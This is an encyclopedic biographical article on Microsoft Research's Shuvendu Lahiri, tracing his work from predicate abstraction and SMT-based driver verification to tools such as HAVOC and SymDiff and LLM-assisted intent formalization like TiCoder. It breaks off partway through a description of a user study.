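# Shuvendu Lahiri: from formal verification to AI-generated code at Microsoft Research

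## Education, doctoral research and career at Microsoft

Shuvendu K. Lahiri is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or chip design does what it should on every possible input. Lahiri studied computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2004 and then joined Microsoft. According to the Microsoft profile *Shuvendu Lahiri*, Lahiri is now a Senior Principal Researcher in the Research in Software Engineering (RiSE) group. On the same page, Lahiri lists tools that Microsoft's product teams have used on code ranging from Windows drivers to blockchain contracts.

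Lahiri co-wrote the main papers of the doctoral years with Randal E. Bryant of Carnegie Mellon. Lahiri spent the summer of 2003 at Microsoft as a graduate student, and a 2004 conference paper still lists Carnegie Mellon as the affiliation. The earliest technical report in Microsoft's list of Lahiri's publications dates from October 2005, so the permanent post probably began in 2004 or 2005.

Proving that a program is correct requires a precise statement of what it should do, and most programs lack one. In his early research, Lahiri took that statement as given and worked on automating the proof. His later research has moved towards the statement itself and who or what should write it.

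### Specifications, proofs and solvers

A specification is a precise, checkable statement of what a program should do, not how it does it. For a sorting routine, it might require that the output be in order and contain exactly the items of the input. Any sorting method can meet it. The specification of a single procedure usually consists of a precondition, which must hold when other code calls the procedure, and a postcondition, which the procedure then guarantees when it returns.

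Testing runs a program on chosen inputs, while formal verification checks whether it meets its specification for every permitted input by turning that question into one about a formula. Suppose a procedure takes a whole number a and returns a + 1, with the precondition a > 1 and the postcondition that the result exceeds 2. A counterexample would be a number for which a > 1 and a + 1 ≤ 2 both hold. No such number exists, which proves without running the procedure that it meets its specification for every permitted input.

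Verification tools search for such numbers with a decision procedure, an algorithm that always stops with a correct yes or no for any formula of a certain class. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines decision procedures for several kinds of data, such as numbers and arrays. In *Z3 is OSS!*, a note on Microsoft's Z3 solver, Wheeler (2015) gives the example "a<5 and a>1", which 2, 3 and 4 all satisfy. Older SAT solvers handle only variables that are true or false. If an SMT solver finds values that satisfy the formula for a counterexample, the programmer has a concrete failing case, and if it establishes that no such values exist, the proof is complete.

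The proof is only as useful as the specification. If the specification for the sorting routine requires only that the output be ordered, a routine that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies it.

### Predicate abstraction

Loops make this harder because a loop may run any number of times, so no single formula of fixed length describes every run. The usual solution is to find an invariant, a statement that holds each time the program returns to the same point in the loop. Finding invariants by hand takes skill and patience. Predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced in 1997, builds them from a list of simple candidate statements called predicates.

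Suppose two counters, x and y, both start at 0, and each pass of a loop adds 1 to x and then 1 to y. The claim is that x = y after every pass. The pairs of values run (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and so on without end, so no tool can check them one by one. Instead of the values, the tool tracks only two predicates, x = y and x = y + 1.

At the start x = y is true and x = y + 1 is false. Now the program adds 1 to x. To find out what becomes of the predicate x = y + 1, the tool sends the solver this formula, in which x′ is the new value of x:

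x = y and x′ = x + 1 and x′ ≠ y + 1

No values satisfy the query, so x = y + 1 must be true after the step. A similar query shows that x = y must now be false. Next the program adds 1 to y. The tool checks whether x = y + 1, y′ = y + 1 and x ≠ y′ can all hold together. They cannot, so x = y is true again, and one more query shows that x = y + 1 is false. The loop has returned to the abstract state where it began. Two abstract states therefore represent the infinitely many real ones, and x = y holds at the end of every pass.

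The result depends on the choice of predicates. If the tool tracked only x = y, it would record after the first step only that x and y differ. Adding 1 to y might then make them equal (if x was 5 and y was 4) or leave them unequal (if x was 5 and y was 3), so the tool would have to report a possible failure that the real program can never reach. Predicate abstraction allows such false alarms by design, but every real run has a counterpart among the abstract ones, so a proof about the abstract program also holds for the real one.

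### The doctoral thesis and UCLID

Lahiri's thesis is titled *Unbounded System Verification using Decision Procedure and Predicate Abstraction*, according to Microsoft's biographical page. "Unbounded" refers to systems with no fixed size, such as a memory with any number of cells or a protocol among any number of processors. A proof for four processors does not cover five, and designers want a proof that covers any number.

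The work used UCLID, a system for modelling and verifying such designs that Bryant, Lahiri and Sanjit Seshia presented in 2002. Its logic, CLU, is deliberately small. It has true-or-false values, integers to which a formula may only add or subtract constants, and "uninterpreted" functions. The solver may assume only that such a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so the function can stand for a processor's arithmetic unit when the proof does not depend on what the unit computes. A memory is a function from addresses to contents, and writing the value d at address a produces a new function that returns d at a and the old contents everywhere else. Neither the size of the memory nor the number of processes appears as a number, so a single proof holds for all sizes. Keeping the logic small limits what it can express. For example, CLU has no general multiplication and no way to write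 iteration or recursion inside a formula.

Earlier tools for predicate abstraction could handle only a few predicates, because k predicates have up to 2^k combinations of truth values and the tools made too many separate calls to a theorem prover. In 2003, Lahiri, Bryant and Byron Cook published a paper on a symbolic approach that avoided this problem. Their method writes one formula for a whole step of the program, with a true-or-false variable for each predicate's value after the step. It then translates the formula into purely Boolean form, adding constraints that rule out impossible combinations, and passes it to a SAT solver. The solver returns one combination that can occur. The tool records it, adds a condition that excludes it, and repeats the process until no solutions remain.

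For the step that adds 1 to x, the first call returns the combination "x = y false, x = y + 1 true" and the second returns nothing. Making two calls for four conceivable combinations saves little, but 26 predicates have more than 67 million combinations, and the tool makes calls only for those that can arise. The method can also replace the SAT solver with binary decision diagrams, compact graphs for Boolean functions that Bryant described in 1986.

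A further difficulty with systems of any size is that their invariants usually cover all processes at once. For example, "at most one process is in its critical section" means that for every i and j, if processes i and j are both in the critical section, then i = j. In ordinary predicate abstraction, the user has to include "for every" inside a predicate, which makes the predicate nearly as complicated as the invariant. *Predicate Abstraction with Indexed Predicates* (Lahiri and Bryant, 2007) lets predicates contain free index variables instead. The user supplies "i is in the critical section", "j is in the critical section" and "i = j", and the tool finds the combination that always holds and puts "for every i and j" in front of it. Lahiri and Bryant acknowledge that Cormac Flanagan and Shaz Qadeer had used a similar idea in 2002 for loops over arrays. The 2007 paper added a formal argument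 for the method's soundness and applied it to distributed systems.

The main test was a cache coherence protocol devised by Steven German of IBM. In this protocol, many clients keep local copies of the same memory, and a central process grants them shared or exclusive access. Lahiri and Bryant proved that when one client has exclusive access, every other client's copy is marked invalid. They proved this for any number of clients, first with channels that hold one message and then with queues of unlimited length.

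| Model of German's protocol | Predicates | Rounds until no new states appeared | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-message channels, one index | 13 | 9 | 14 seconds |
| One-message channels, two indices | 16 | 12 | 41 seconds |
| Unlimited queues | 26 | 17 | 1,435 seconds |

Lahiri and Bryant believed they were the first to verify the version with unlimited queues. But the running time rises steeply, and eliminating variables from the Boolean formulas took 1,227 of the 1,435 seconds, even though the symbolic method was meant to speed up that step.

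Another case was a processor that executes instructions out of their written order. An earlier proof in UCLID had required 13 handwritten invariants. The new proof required no handwritten invariants, only 13 simple predicates.

People still had to write the property and pick the predicates. Most predicates came straight from the description of the protocol, but Lahiri and Bryant added a couple for the unlimited queues after studying failed proofs. Two of the three models also needed an extra variable to record which client last received exclusive access. For many logics, no algorithm can decide every formula that begins with "for every", so the tool tries a finite selection of instances. It may therefore fail to prove a true claim, though it never accepts a false one.

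### Zapato and Static Driver Verifier

This research reached a product through work on Windows device drivers, the programs that connect hardware to the operating system. In *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers*, Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2006) attributed 85% of system crashes in Windows XP to driver bugs. Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani had started the SLAM project at Microsoft Research in 2000 to check whether drivers obey the rules for using Windows. SLAM's engine became the core of Static Driver Verifier, a tool for driver developers.

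SLAM uses predicate abstraction but finds the predicates itself. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) illustrates this with the rule that a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. In the example, the code acquires the lock if x > 0 and later releases it if x > 0. SLAM's first abstraction tracks only whether the lock is held, so it contains a path that releases the lock without acquiring it. A theorem prover then checks that path in the original program. The alarm is false because the path requires x > 0 to be false and then true without x changing. SLAM adds x > 0 to its predicates and repeats the analysis, which now proves that the code follows the rule.

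Early versions of SLAM used Simplify, a prover from outside Microsoft whose licence did not allow the company to release it with SLAM. According to Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*, Lahiri, "a graduate student from CMU with a strong background in theorem proving", came for the summer of 2003 to help build a replacement. The new prover, Zapato, worked with a SAT solver by Lintao Zhang of Microsoft. By that autumn it had replaced Simplify, with identical performance and the same results on the project's regression tests. In *Zapato*, Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) describe it as a fast, lightweight prover made specifically for the queries that arise when a tool refines an abstraction. Lahiri calls it the first SMT solver that Microsoft shipped.

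Lahiri continued to work on provers after the doctorate. In *Zap* (2005), Ball, Lahiri and Musuvathi argued that program analysis needs provers to offer a richer set of operations than deciding one formula at a time. *Predicate Abstraction via Symbolic Decision Procedures*, by Lahiri, Ball and Cook, presented one such operation, which computes the answer to a whole predicate abstraction query as a single compact expression and avoids exponential running time for two common logics. The early evaluation used queries from SLAM's work on drivers.

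By 2010 SLAM used Z3, the solver in Wheeler's note, instead of Zapato. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) cites the algorithm of Lahiri, Ball and Cook as the one both the old and new engines used for predicate abstraction. In the paper's comparison on 69 drivers, the new engine cut the share of false alarms and useless results from 25.7% to under 4% for one widely used class of driver. Both engines shared the algorithm, so the gain came from other changes. Microsoft made the tool a compulsory check for its own Windows 7 drivers, where it found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers after all the other tools had run. With Windows 8.1 the company replaced SLAM with Corral, another SMT-based engine (*Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral*, 2014).

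Drivers suited this kind of tool partly because thousands of them use the same Windows interface, so one rule about it applies to all of them. This made specifications easier to obtain, write and maintain, tasks that Ball and colleagues had named among the most difficult aspects of formal methods. Even so, writing the rules was slow at first, and a senior manager remarked that it took a Ph.D. to develop them. The team later drew up guidelines, and specialists in formal verification wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in the Windows 7 version. Engineers and interns without that training wrote or revised the others.

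In addition to the rules, the team had to write a simplified model of Windows, because a driver is not a complete program: Windows calls the driver, and the driver calls Windows. Such a model is an environment assumption, meaning an assumption that a proof relies on about the callers, libraries and inputs outside the code being checked. If the model is wrong, the tool can report bugs that would not occur on a real system or miss bugs that would. Most software has neither a shared set of rules like this nor a team to model its environment.

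### Honours

The thesis won the 2005 Outstanding Ph.D. Dissertation Award of SIGDA, the design automation group of the Association for Computing Machinery.

In 2021 Lahiri shared the Computer-Aided Verification conference (CAV) award for "pioneering contributions to the foundations of the theory and practice" of SMT. CAV, one of the field's main meetings, had him as programme co-chair the year before. CAV (2021) dates the start of the field to 2002, when several research groups independently began to use the new, much faster SAT solvers as the main tool for reasoning about richer kinds of data. The translation of UCLID's logic into Boolean form dates from that period. The 21 recipients split the $10,000 prize equally. The others were Gilles Audemard, Clark Barrett, Piergiorgio Bertoli, Nikolaj Bjørner, Randal Bryant, Alessandro Cimatti, David Dill, Bruno Dutertre, Harald Ganzinger (who had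 died in 2004), George Hagen, Artur Korniłowicz, Leonardo de Moura, Robert Nieuwenhuis, Albert Oliveras, Harald Rueß, Roberto Sebastiani, Sanjit Seshia, Ofer Strichman, Aaron Stump and Cesare Tinelli.

Two of Lahiri's papers on software testing also won awards at the International Conference on Software Engineering. The 2007 paper on Randoop, a tool that generates tests automatically, received the ten-year Most Influential Paper Award in 2017. A paper on TOGA, a neural method for producing the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct, received a distinguished paper award in 2022.

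## Checking code that has no written specification

Ordinary production code lacked the ready-made rules that drivers had. A tool that checks one procedure at a time needs a precondition and a postcondition for almost every procedure, and large components have thousands of procedures. In *Towards Scalable Modular Checking of User-Defined Properties*, Ball, Hackett, Lahiri and colleagues (2010) gave this burden as the reason companies had seldom used such tools on large software. In much of his work between about 2005 and 2020, Lahiri tried to obtain a usable specification from something that already existed, such as a known security flaw or an earlier version of the same program.

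### HAVOC and the 2013 security audit

HAVOC, which Lahiri built with Shaz Qadeer and others, checks C programs. It first translates them into Boogie, a small language for verification tools that Robert DeLine and Rustan Leino of Microsoft Research described in 2005. Boogie's only data types are true-or-false values, whole numbers and arrays of these. It also has preconditions, postconditions and assertions. An assertion is a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches it. The translation represents the computer's memory as a set of arrays, so following a pointer in C becomes looking up an array entry in Boogie. The Boogie verifier then turns each procedure into a formula for an SMT solver.

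Any language with a translator into Boogie can use the same verifier, and Lahiri's later tools relied on this. The translators take years to build. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) still describes such efforts as slow and limited to a handful of languages.

When procedure A calls procedure B, HAVOC checks that A meets B's precondition and then relies on B's postcondition without looking at B's code. This keeps the formulas small, but B needs a specification. HAVOC infers many specifications with a variant of Houdini, an algorithm that Cormac Flanagan and Leino published in 2001. The user writes a few templates, and the tool attaches them as candidate specifications to every procedure they fit. Houdini first assumes that all the candidates are true, then checks each procedure and deletes any candidate it cannot prove. Because other proofs may have relied on a deleted candidate,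 it rechecks the affected procedures. It stops when every remaining candidate has a proof.

For example, one rule in the 2013 audit was that a program must never request a block of memory of size zero. The templates for this rule were "the parameter is not 0" and "the result is not 0", applied to every procedure that takes and returns whole numbers. If a procedure requests n bytes and all its callers pass a number other than 0, Houdini keeps "n is not 0" as its precondition and the warning disappears. The tool kept 42,160 of 75,162 candidates for this rule.

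In an early trial, Hackett, Lahiri and colleagues (2008) checked whether a Windows component with more than 300,000 lines of code and 1,500 procedures followed its synchronization rules. They found 45 serious bugs, most of which the developers had fixed by the time of the report.

The audit with Julien Vanegue, then at Microsoft, was much larger. When someone reports a vulnerability, Microsoft's security engineers search the rest of the code for variants of it, because attackers will do the same. *Towards practical reactive security audit using extended static checkers* (Vanegue and Lahiri, 2013) describes a year of such searches in Windows and Internet Explorer. Vanegue and Lahiri used HAVOC-LITE, a new version of HAVOC that could handle C++ and modules with hundreds of thousands of procedures. They checked the code for seven properties, which came from flaws in recent security bulletins.

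| Property | Lines of code | Warnings before inference | Warnings after inference | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory request has size zero | 2.8 million | 71 | 50 | 9 |
| Every new array has at least one element | 1.2 million | 45 | 35 | 0 |
| Code initializes a variant before using it | 6.5 million | 216 | 117 | 5 |
| Code uses a variant only as the type it holds | 6.5 million | 83 | 68 | 8 |
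| Code releases an interface only after acquiring it | 2 million | 746 | 672 | 4 |
| Programs load libraries by their full path | 20 million | 280 | not run | 35 |
| Browser data functions report success only if they succeed | 2.5 million | 82 | not run | 2 |

(A variant is a container that can hold several types of data, with a tag that records which type it currently holds.)

These 63 flaws and seven more from an earlier check of pointers passed to the Windows kernel make up the paper's total of "around 70". The translation into Boogie also exposed more than 30 errors in one driver before any proof began. The driver used procedures that return nothing where the calling code expected a number, so leftover data could leak to an ordinary program.

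The 672 warnings about interfaces were too many to review. A sample showed that most arose because the tool could not determine how called procedures changed memory, so Vanegue and Lahiri set it to assume that calls leave memory unchanged. This assumption is not always true, and it hides any flaw that depends on a call changing memory. It reduced the warnings to three, all of them real flaws, although the paper's results table lists four for this property.

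Even with this shortcut, about 635 warnings remained across the seven properties, roughly ten for each confirmed flaw. A security expert could review 25 to 50 a day, so reading them all would take 13 to 25 days, and a single difficult warning could take up to four hours. Vanegue and Lahiri considered this less work than a manual audit, which they estimated would take weeks or months, but they did not do one for comparison.

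Lahiri calls HAVOC the first scalable checker of its kind for C and C++ and writes that a Microsoft security team used it extensively. The audit supports the claim about use but also shows that people still supplied much of the specification. Engineers had to write each property and choose the templates, and the tool inferred only the rest.

### SymDiff and differential assertion checking

A property drawn from a past vulnerability covers only one class of flaw. When programmers revise existing code, the previous version is a much fuller description of what the program should do. *SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) presented a tool that compares two versions of a program. It combines them into one Boogie program that runs both from the same starting state and asserts that their results are equal. If the assertion can fail, the solver supplies an input on which the versions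 differ. Because the tool compares the versions in Boogie, it can work on C, C# and x86 machine code.

Full equality is often too strict, because programmers usually edit code to change its behaviour, and the tool reports every intended change along with the unintended ones. In 2013 Lahiri, Kenneth McMillan, Chris Hawblitzel and others proposed a weaker comparison called differential assertion checking, which searches for an input on which all assertions hold in the old version and at least one fails in the new version.

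Suppose the old code is

    if (p != null) { *p = 1; }

and the new code is

    *p = 1;

Here p is a pointer, meaning a variable that holds a memory address, and `*p = 1` writes 1 at that address. A null pointer refers to no valid address, and writing through one normally crashes the program. The checker therefore adds the assertion p ≠ null before each write. In the old code the write happens only if p ≠ null, so the assertion never fails. In the new code it fails when p is null. The question for the solver is whether this formula can be true:

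(p ≠ null implies p ≠ null) and p = null

The first part is true when the old version passes, and the second when the new version fails. A null p satisfies both, so the tool reports it.

If neither version contained the test, the formula would be "p ≠ null and p = null", which no value of p satisfies, so the tool would report nothing. An ordinary checker would warn about both versions unless someone wrote the precondition that p is not null. Comparing the versions makes that precondition unnecessary, but if a caller does pass null, both versions have the same bug and the tool misses it.

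Hawblitzel, Lahiri and engineers at Microsoft applied SymDiff to the just-in-time compiler of .NET, Microsoft's platform for running programs in C# and other languages. This compiler produces machine code on the user's own computer, so a faulty update can break programs that used to work. Their 2013 paper, *Will You Still Compile Me Tomorrow?*, compared the output of successive monthly versions over seven months, for two lines of development and two types of processor. They sampled 29,300 pairs of compiled procedures, and SymDiff reported an average of 2.2% of them as different.

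The rate was low largely because the compiler changed little from month to month. About 90% of the pairs for x86 processors matched instruction for instruction, so a simple text comparison would have shown that they were equivalent. For ARM processors the share was below 70%, so more pairs needed the solver. When the researchers compared optimized with unoptimized code from the same compiler, the tool reported about 19% of pairs as different. It reported 29% as different when they compared x86 code with ARM code.

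The .NET test team then ran the tool on more than 500,000 procedures and found 12 bugs that extensive testing had missed. Six could make programs behave incorrectly, and the other six only made them slower. At a rate of 2.2%, half a million procedures would produce about 11,000 reports, far too many to read one by one. The researchers therefore added an analysis that traces each difference to its likely cause and groups similar cases. In a sample from the monthly comparisons, it grouped 60 of 111 cases.

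To measure how many errors the tool missed, the researchers altered one instruction in each of 630 procedures. The tool judged 69 of the altered procedures equivalent to the originals. Inspection by hand showed that 50 were equivalent, for instance because the change affected a value that nothing used later. The tool had missed the errors in the other 19, or 3% of the 630. It missed seven of those because it examined only the first two passes through each loop.

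Hawblitzel and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would miss a bug present in both compiler versions. They suggest first checking one version's output against the source programs, then comparing later versions with that version. Lahiri describes SymDiff as the first tool to compare the meaning of real-world programs in this way. He also says the compiler team used it extensively, which the half million procedures support.

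### Angelic verification

New code has no previous version to compare with. An ordinary verifier then has to allow for every input a caller could pass, including inputs no real caller passes. For example, if a procedure writes through a pointer, the verifier warns that the pointer might be null. For drivers, Microsoft avoided such warnings by modelling Windows, which Lahiri says took decades.

*Angelic Verification* (Das, Lahiri and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool, developed with Akash Lal, that checks whether a reasonable assumption about the callers and libraries would prevent a failure. If so, the tool adopts the assumption and suppresses the warning. Researchers call a verifier "demonic" when it allows for the worst possible environment, so they call one that looks for a favourable environment "angelic".

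The method needs a strict definition of "reasonable", because the assumption that nobody ever calls the procedure would excuse any bug. An acceptable assumption must be concise and use only the kinds of statement the user has allowed, such as "these two pointers are different". It must also be permissive, which means that it may not rule out behaviour the code clearly provides for. Two procedures adapted from the paper show the difference:

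    Baz(y):  *y = 4;

    Bar(x):  if (x != null) { g = 1; } else { g = 2; }
             *x = 5;

Assuming that y is never null removes the warning about Baz, and nothing in the code suggests that y could be null. The same assumption about x would make the write in Bar safe, but then the `else` branch could never run. Whoever wrote that branch presumably expected x to be null sometimes, so the tool rejects the assumption and keeps the warning. The test would protect a write inside the first branch, but this one comes after both branches and runs even when x is null.

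The tool first runs Corral, the ordinary verifier inside Static Driver Verifier, to find a path through the program that ends in a failed assertion. The tool then works backwards along the path to find a condition on the inputs that would prevent the failure, and simplifies that condition to the permitted kinds of statement. To check that the condition is permissive, the user or the tool adds the assertion "false" to the branches that must stay reachable. A verifier can prove that assertion only if no run reaches it. If the new condition lets the verifier prove one of these assertions, the tool reports the original failure. Otherwise it adds the condition to its assumptions and runs Corral again.

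Lahiri and Sam Blackshear had used unreachable code similarly in their 2013 work on almost-correct specifications. Their method starts from the condition that rules out every failure and weakens it just enough that it no longer makes any code unreachable. Das and colleagues describe the method as computationally demanding and limited to one procedure at a time.

In the 2015 evaluation, Lahiri and his colleagues took 18 checks from Static Driver Verifier's test suite, 13 of which involved a real defect, and removed the model of Windows. Corral alone found eight of the defects and gave 25 false alarms. Angelic verification found nine and gave no false alarms. With a simplified version of the code that calls the driver, it found all 13. It took several times as long to run as Static Driver Verifier.

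A second test searched ten Windows modules for null pointers and compared the results with those of PREfix, an internal Microsoft tool whose models a product team had refined over several years. Angelic verification matched 54 of PREfix's 68 reports without any such models, missed nine real defects and gave 11 false alarms. It also found 11 defects that PREfix had missed. Six of these were contradictions within the code, like the one in Bar.

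Microsoft added the method to Static Driver Verifier, and Lahiri, Lal and colleagues (2020), in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*, report on four years of that work. They tested four rules:

| Rule | Code in the trial | Reports | True bugs in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not use null pointers | 192 drivers | 61 | 58 |
| Drivers do not use memory after releasing it | 65 drivers | 69 | 7 |
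| Drivers do not read user-controlled data twice | 1 driver | 11 | 11 |
| Drivers call Windows functions only at a permitted interrupt priority | 797 modules | 29 | 26 |

Reading user-controlled data twice is dangerous because an attacker can change a value after the driver checks it but before the driver uses it. At least ten more null-pointer bugs from internal use brought the total to 112, all but one of them previously unknown. Microsoft reviewers classed at least one null-pointer bug as critical, and the company fixed it in a 2016 Windows security update.

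The 58 out of 61 result is strong evidence that the warnings are reliable, because several of the researchers spent months checking them with driver experts. Not every true bug was a security problem, though. In 12 cases, the developers had already added a check that stops the debug version of the driver if the pointer is null. The seven bugs from 69 reports come from a deliberately broad trial version of the memory rule, which treated any outside function with "free" in its name as releasing memory. The researchers later narrowed the rule.

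Nobody knows how many bugs the 192 drivers contained, so the number the tool missed is unknown. The tool analyses each procedure separately, without the model of how Windows calls the driver, so it misses bugs that occur only after several calls in a particular order. It also gives no warning about Baz, even if a caller outside the code passes null. The tool can raise false alarms too. In three reports, a procedure appeared to release memory too early, but its callers always kept a count that prevented this, and the tool does not infer assumptions about such counts.

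The null-pointer rule has been available to outside driver developers since 2018. By the time of the 2020 paper, Microsoft had released all the rules except the one about reading data twice, which was still in preview. Microsoft also required developers to run Static Driver Verifier on any driver they wanted certified for Windows Server. Lahiri calls angelic verification the first automated static verifier for open programs, which depend on callers or libraries outside the code being checked.

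### Randoop and VeriSol

Randoop, which Lahiri worked on with Carlos Pacheco, Thomas Ball and others, takes a less demanding approach and generates tests instead of proofs. It checks the test results against rules that should hold for almost any program, such as that an object is equal to itself, so nobody has to write a specification for the code under test. However, it can find only errors that its tests trigger, and a general rule cannot detect that a tax calculation uses the wrong rate. Lahiri describes Randoop as one of the first scalable tools for generating tests and says that the .NET team used it extensively on the platform's libraries, but he gives no figures.

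VeriSol checks smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreements such as sales. Lahiri developed it with Yuepeng Wang, Shuo Chen, Isil Dillig and others, and they presented it in 2019. Its specification is a workflow policy that sets out the stages of an agreement and who may move it from one stage to the next. In a sale, the policy might let only the seller accept an offer. Such a policy is short, and the people who design the agreement need one anyway, but a contract can follow the policy and still transfer the wrong amount. Lahiri calls VeriSol the first automated verifier for whole programs in Solidity, a language for smart contracts. He also writes that Microsoft's Azure Blockchain team used it extensively for production contracts, but he gives no figures.

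## Using language models to turn requests into checkable specifications

Programmers mostly describe what they want in ordinary language, through comments, manuals and requests. HAVOC, SymDiff and angelic verification worked from code or from rules that someone had already written in logic, so they could not use that text. From 2021, Lahiri and his colleagues published work using neural networks, first to predict what programmers would do and then to translate English into specifications. For the translation they used large language models, networks trained on very large amounts of text and code.

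### From checking merges to predicting them

Lahiri's work on merging shows the change of method. When two programmers edit separate copies of a file, a merge tool combines their changes, usually by comparing lines of text. If both programmers fix the same bug by adding 1 to x, but in different places, the tool keeps both new lines and the merged program adds 2.

*Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri, 2018) presented SafeMerge, a tool that looks for such errors. It compares the results of the original program, the two edited copies and the merge. If an edited copy's result differs from the original's, the merge's result must match that copy's. If neither copy's result differs, all four results must match. In the example, with x starting at 0, the original returns 0, both copies return 1 and the merge returns 2, so the check fails. As with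 SymDiff, the other versions of the program take the place of a written specification. SafeMerge proved 75% of 52 merges from GitHub free of such conflicts and found eleven real violations.

SafeMerge can check a finished merge but cannot produce one. When two edits touch the same lines, ordinary merge tools leave a programmer to resolve the conflict. In *DeepMerge*, Dinella, Mytkowicz and colleagues (2021) found that about 80% of programmers' resolutions contained no new lines, only a selection or rearrangement of existing ones. They trained a neural network to select and arrange the lines in JavaScript programs. It reproduced the programmer's resolution in 37% of the harder cases, compared with 4% for an earlier tool that used the structure of the code.

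Its successor, MergeBERT, works on individual words and symbols and chooses among nine patterns, such as taking one programmer's text or putting one after the other. In *Program Merge Conflict Resolution via Neural Transformers* (2021), Svyatkovskiy, Mytkowicz and colleagues reported an accuracy of 63–68%. They also asked 25 developers to judge its suggestions on 122 conflicts from their own projects. The developers found more of them acceptable than the accuracy figure implied, because a suggestion can differ from the original programmer's resolution and still be right. Both networks learn from what programmers did in the past, without proving anything about the merged program.

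### TOGA

TOGA applied the same kind of prediction to tests. A unit test has a prefix, which runs the code to reach some state, and an oracle, which is the condition that should then hold. For a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed), the prefix might start with an empty stack, add one item and remove it. The oracle would be that the stack is empty.

Test generators such as Randoop and EvoSuite produce prefixes automatically but have no information about what the programmer intended. EvoSuite runs the code and uses whatever the code returns as the expected result. If a bug makes the removal procedure do nothing, EvoSuite generates a test asserting that one item remains, and the test passes.

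*TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) predicts the oracle from the prefix, the procedure's name and parameters, and any documentation. It does not need the procedure's code, so a bug there cannot distort its predictions in this way. It first lists a few candidate oracles that follow common patterns, then uses neural networks to rank them. The patterns cover 82% of the tests in a large collection written by developers.

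With prefixes from EvoSuite, TOGA found 57 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of 835 real bugs from Java projects with the faulty and corrected code for each. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023), a later evaluation, found that in 38 of these cases the prefix exposed the bug by causing an error that the test did not handle. Only the other 19 depended on an assertion or an expected error that TOGA had predicted.

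### Intent formalization

An oracle covers a single test, but the same idea extends to whole specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines the term as the automatic translation of a user's informal intent into checkable specifications. This translation is meant to close what Lahiri calls the "intent gap", the mismatch between what a user means and what the program does.

The simplest specification is a test with one input and its expected output. An assertion in an ordinary language such as Python covers many inputs, and the computer checks it each time the program runs. Verification-aware languages such as Dafny, F* and Verus have built-in specifications and proof checking, so a verifier can check before the program runs that it meets its specification for every input. The most complete specifications, written in a special-purpose language, describe a task in enough detail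 for a tool to generate the program.

A specification can be useful even if it settles only the point on which a request is ambiguous. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program might keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Both readings are reasonable, but the programmer in the example wanted the second.

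A postcondition can express that choice. Lahiri gives a version that amounts to this in Python:

    assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
    assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. It rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 occurs twice in the original. GPT-4 generated essentially this line in the 2023 study. On its own, the line also accepts an empty list, which has no numbers to break the rule. The second line requires every number that occurs once in the original to appear in the result, so the empty list now fails. The two lines together still accept [4, 3, 1], because neither checks order.

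### TiCoder

In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) describe TiCoder, a system they designed to find out what a user means by asking about tests. Lahiri credits TiCoder, in a 2024 paper, with introducing the term "user-intent formalization". One of their examples is a request for a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The request doesn't make clear whether "aa_bb_cc" should count, so TiCoder asks, and a user who wants exactly two sequences answers no.

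To choose a useful test to show the user, TiCoder has a language model write many candidate programs and, separately, many tests. It runs every test on every program, counts how many programs pass and how many fail each test, and scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. With ten programs, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, one that nine pass scores 1/9, and one that all ten pass scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. If the user accepts it, TiCoder discards the programs that fail, and if the user rejects it, TiCoder discards the programs that pass. The user can also answer "undefined", for example when a test calls a square root function on −4, and TiCoder then discards nothing.

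If a test splits the programs evenly, either answer from the user eliminates about half of them. Programmers can rerun the tests the user accepts whenever the code changes. However, TiCoder can choose only among the programs the model has written. If they all reflect the same misreading of the request, no test separates them, and the user gets no sign of the mistake.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues measured the effect with simulated users. The table shows the share of the 427 short Python tasks in MBPP for which the top-ranked program was correct. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are of historical interest only.

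| Model | Without TiCoder | After one answer | After five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9% | 28.6% | 53.7% |
| code-davinci-002 (Codex) | 48.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.9% | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4-32k | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% |

The stronger models gained less, and most of their gain came from the first answer. The simulated user answered from a hidden correct solution and never made a mistake, so these figures are an upper limit. In a second version of TiCoder, the user also corrects the output of a wrong test. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five answers, but the detailed results for this second version average 33.5 points across all models and both task sets.

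### The TiCoder user study

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with 15 people. Lahiri's 2026 article describes them as professional developers, but the original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three programming tasks, deciding in each which of several AI-written programs, if any, was correct.

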